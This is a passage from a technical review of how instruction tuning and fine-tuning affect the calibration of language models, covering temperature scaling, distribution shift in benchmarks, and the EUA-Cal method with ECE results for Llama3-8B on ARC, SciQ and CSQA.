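The study didn't test temperature scaling. Hu and colleagues object that it can't improve accuracy and needs labelled data for each task. They are right about accuracy, but their point about labelled data assumes that a temperature fitted on one task wouldn't work on another. They didn't check this, and for zero-shot CLIP such temperatures often do work on other tasks. A user who wants calibrated answers and full instruction following might do better to keep the tuned model and fit a temperature.

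### Whether these benchmarks are shifted data

MNLI and TwitterPPDB are shifted data in the sense used for images, with the same classes as the training data but a different source. MMLU-Pro and GPQA don't fit that definition well because they have no fixed classes, since the letter A stands for a different answer in each question.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) treats the instruction-tuning data as in-distribution and the benchmarks as shifted, following the framework that Oh and colleagues developed for CLIP. This is reasonable because conversations and instructions differ from exam questions, but it makes nearly every benchmark shifted. Hu and colleagues found that ECE rises with tuning and falls with interpolation. Because they report no calibration results on the tuning data, they can't show that tuning harms calibration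 more on shifted data, which was the main finding for CLIP. Outsiders also often don't know what the tuning data contained, so some benchmarks may be less shifted than they seem.

### When fine-tuning loses uncertainty

Xie, Tang and colleagues' *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to the image experiments because they chose the fine-tuning data themselves. They trained language models with LoRA to answer multiple-choice questions and measured calibration during training. ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy went from 93.0% early in training to 93.4% at the end, but its ECE more than doubled, from 0.028 to 0.063. Qwen3-8B's ECE rose less, from 0.024 to 0.031, and its accuracy improved more.

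They argue that the early model still has low confidence on questions that resemble more than one class, and that further training makes it more certain about those too. This agrees with what Lv and colleagues saw when they tuned CLIP's prompts, and with the earlier argument about the training loss.

The remedy, EUA-Cal, freezes an early copy of the model, taken either before fine-tuning or after only 5 to 15 training steps, and trains with two extra penalties. One keeps the new predictions close to the early model's predictions. The other keeps them close to probabilities based on how similar the early model's features for each question are to the average features of each class. CaRot's distillation term works similarly.

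To test calibration under shift, Xie and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then tested it on harder questions from the same collection (ARC-Challenge), on SciQ, and on questions about everyday common sense (CSQA).

| Test set | Plain accuracy | Plain ECE | EUA-Cal accuracy | EUA-Cal ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (tuning source) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.7% | 0.017 |
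| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 92.2% | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 77.6% | 0.093 |
| CSQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 73.1% | 0.125 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model's mean confidence was 0.99 on ARC-Easy and 0.97 on CSQA, assuming it was overconfident throughout, even though its accuracy was 21 points lower on CSQA. SciQ comes from a different source but was no harder for the model, and its ECE was close to that on ARC-Easy. A change of source therefore did little harm to calibration here unless it also lowered accuracy.

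EUA-Cal roughly halved the ECE on the two harder sets but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by two points. Its mean confidence fell from about 0.94 on ARC-Easy to 0.86 on CSQA, less than half the drop in accuracy.

Using the early model as the reference matters more on some datasets than others. When Xie and colleagues tuned on ARC-Challenge, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.172 to 0.036 with the early reference and to 0.097 with a late one, so some of the benefit there seems to come from softer training targets in general. On ARC-Easy, the late reference gave no benefit.

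The results under distribution shift omit the untuned Llama3-8B, so they show that EUA-Cal is better than plain fine-tuning, but not how much fine-tuning worsened calibration on those three datasets. They also omit temperature scaling and weight interpolation. Testing the base model, the tuned model and interpolations between their weights on the same four datasets would be the closest equivalent to the CLIP experiments, and it would need no new data.
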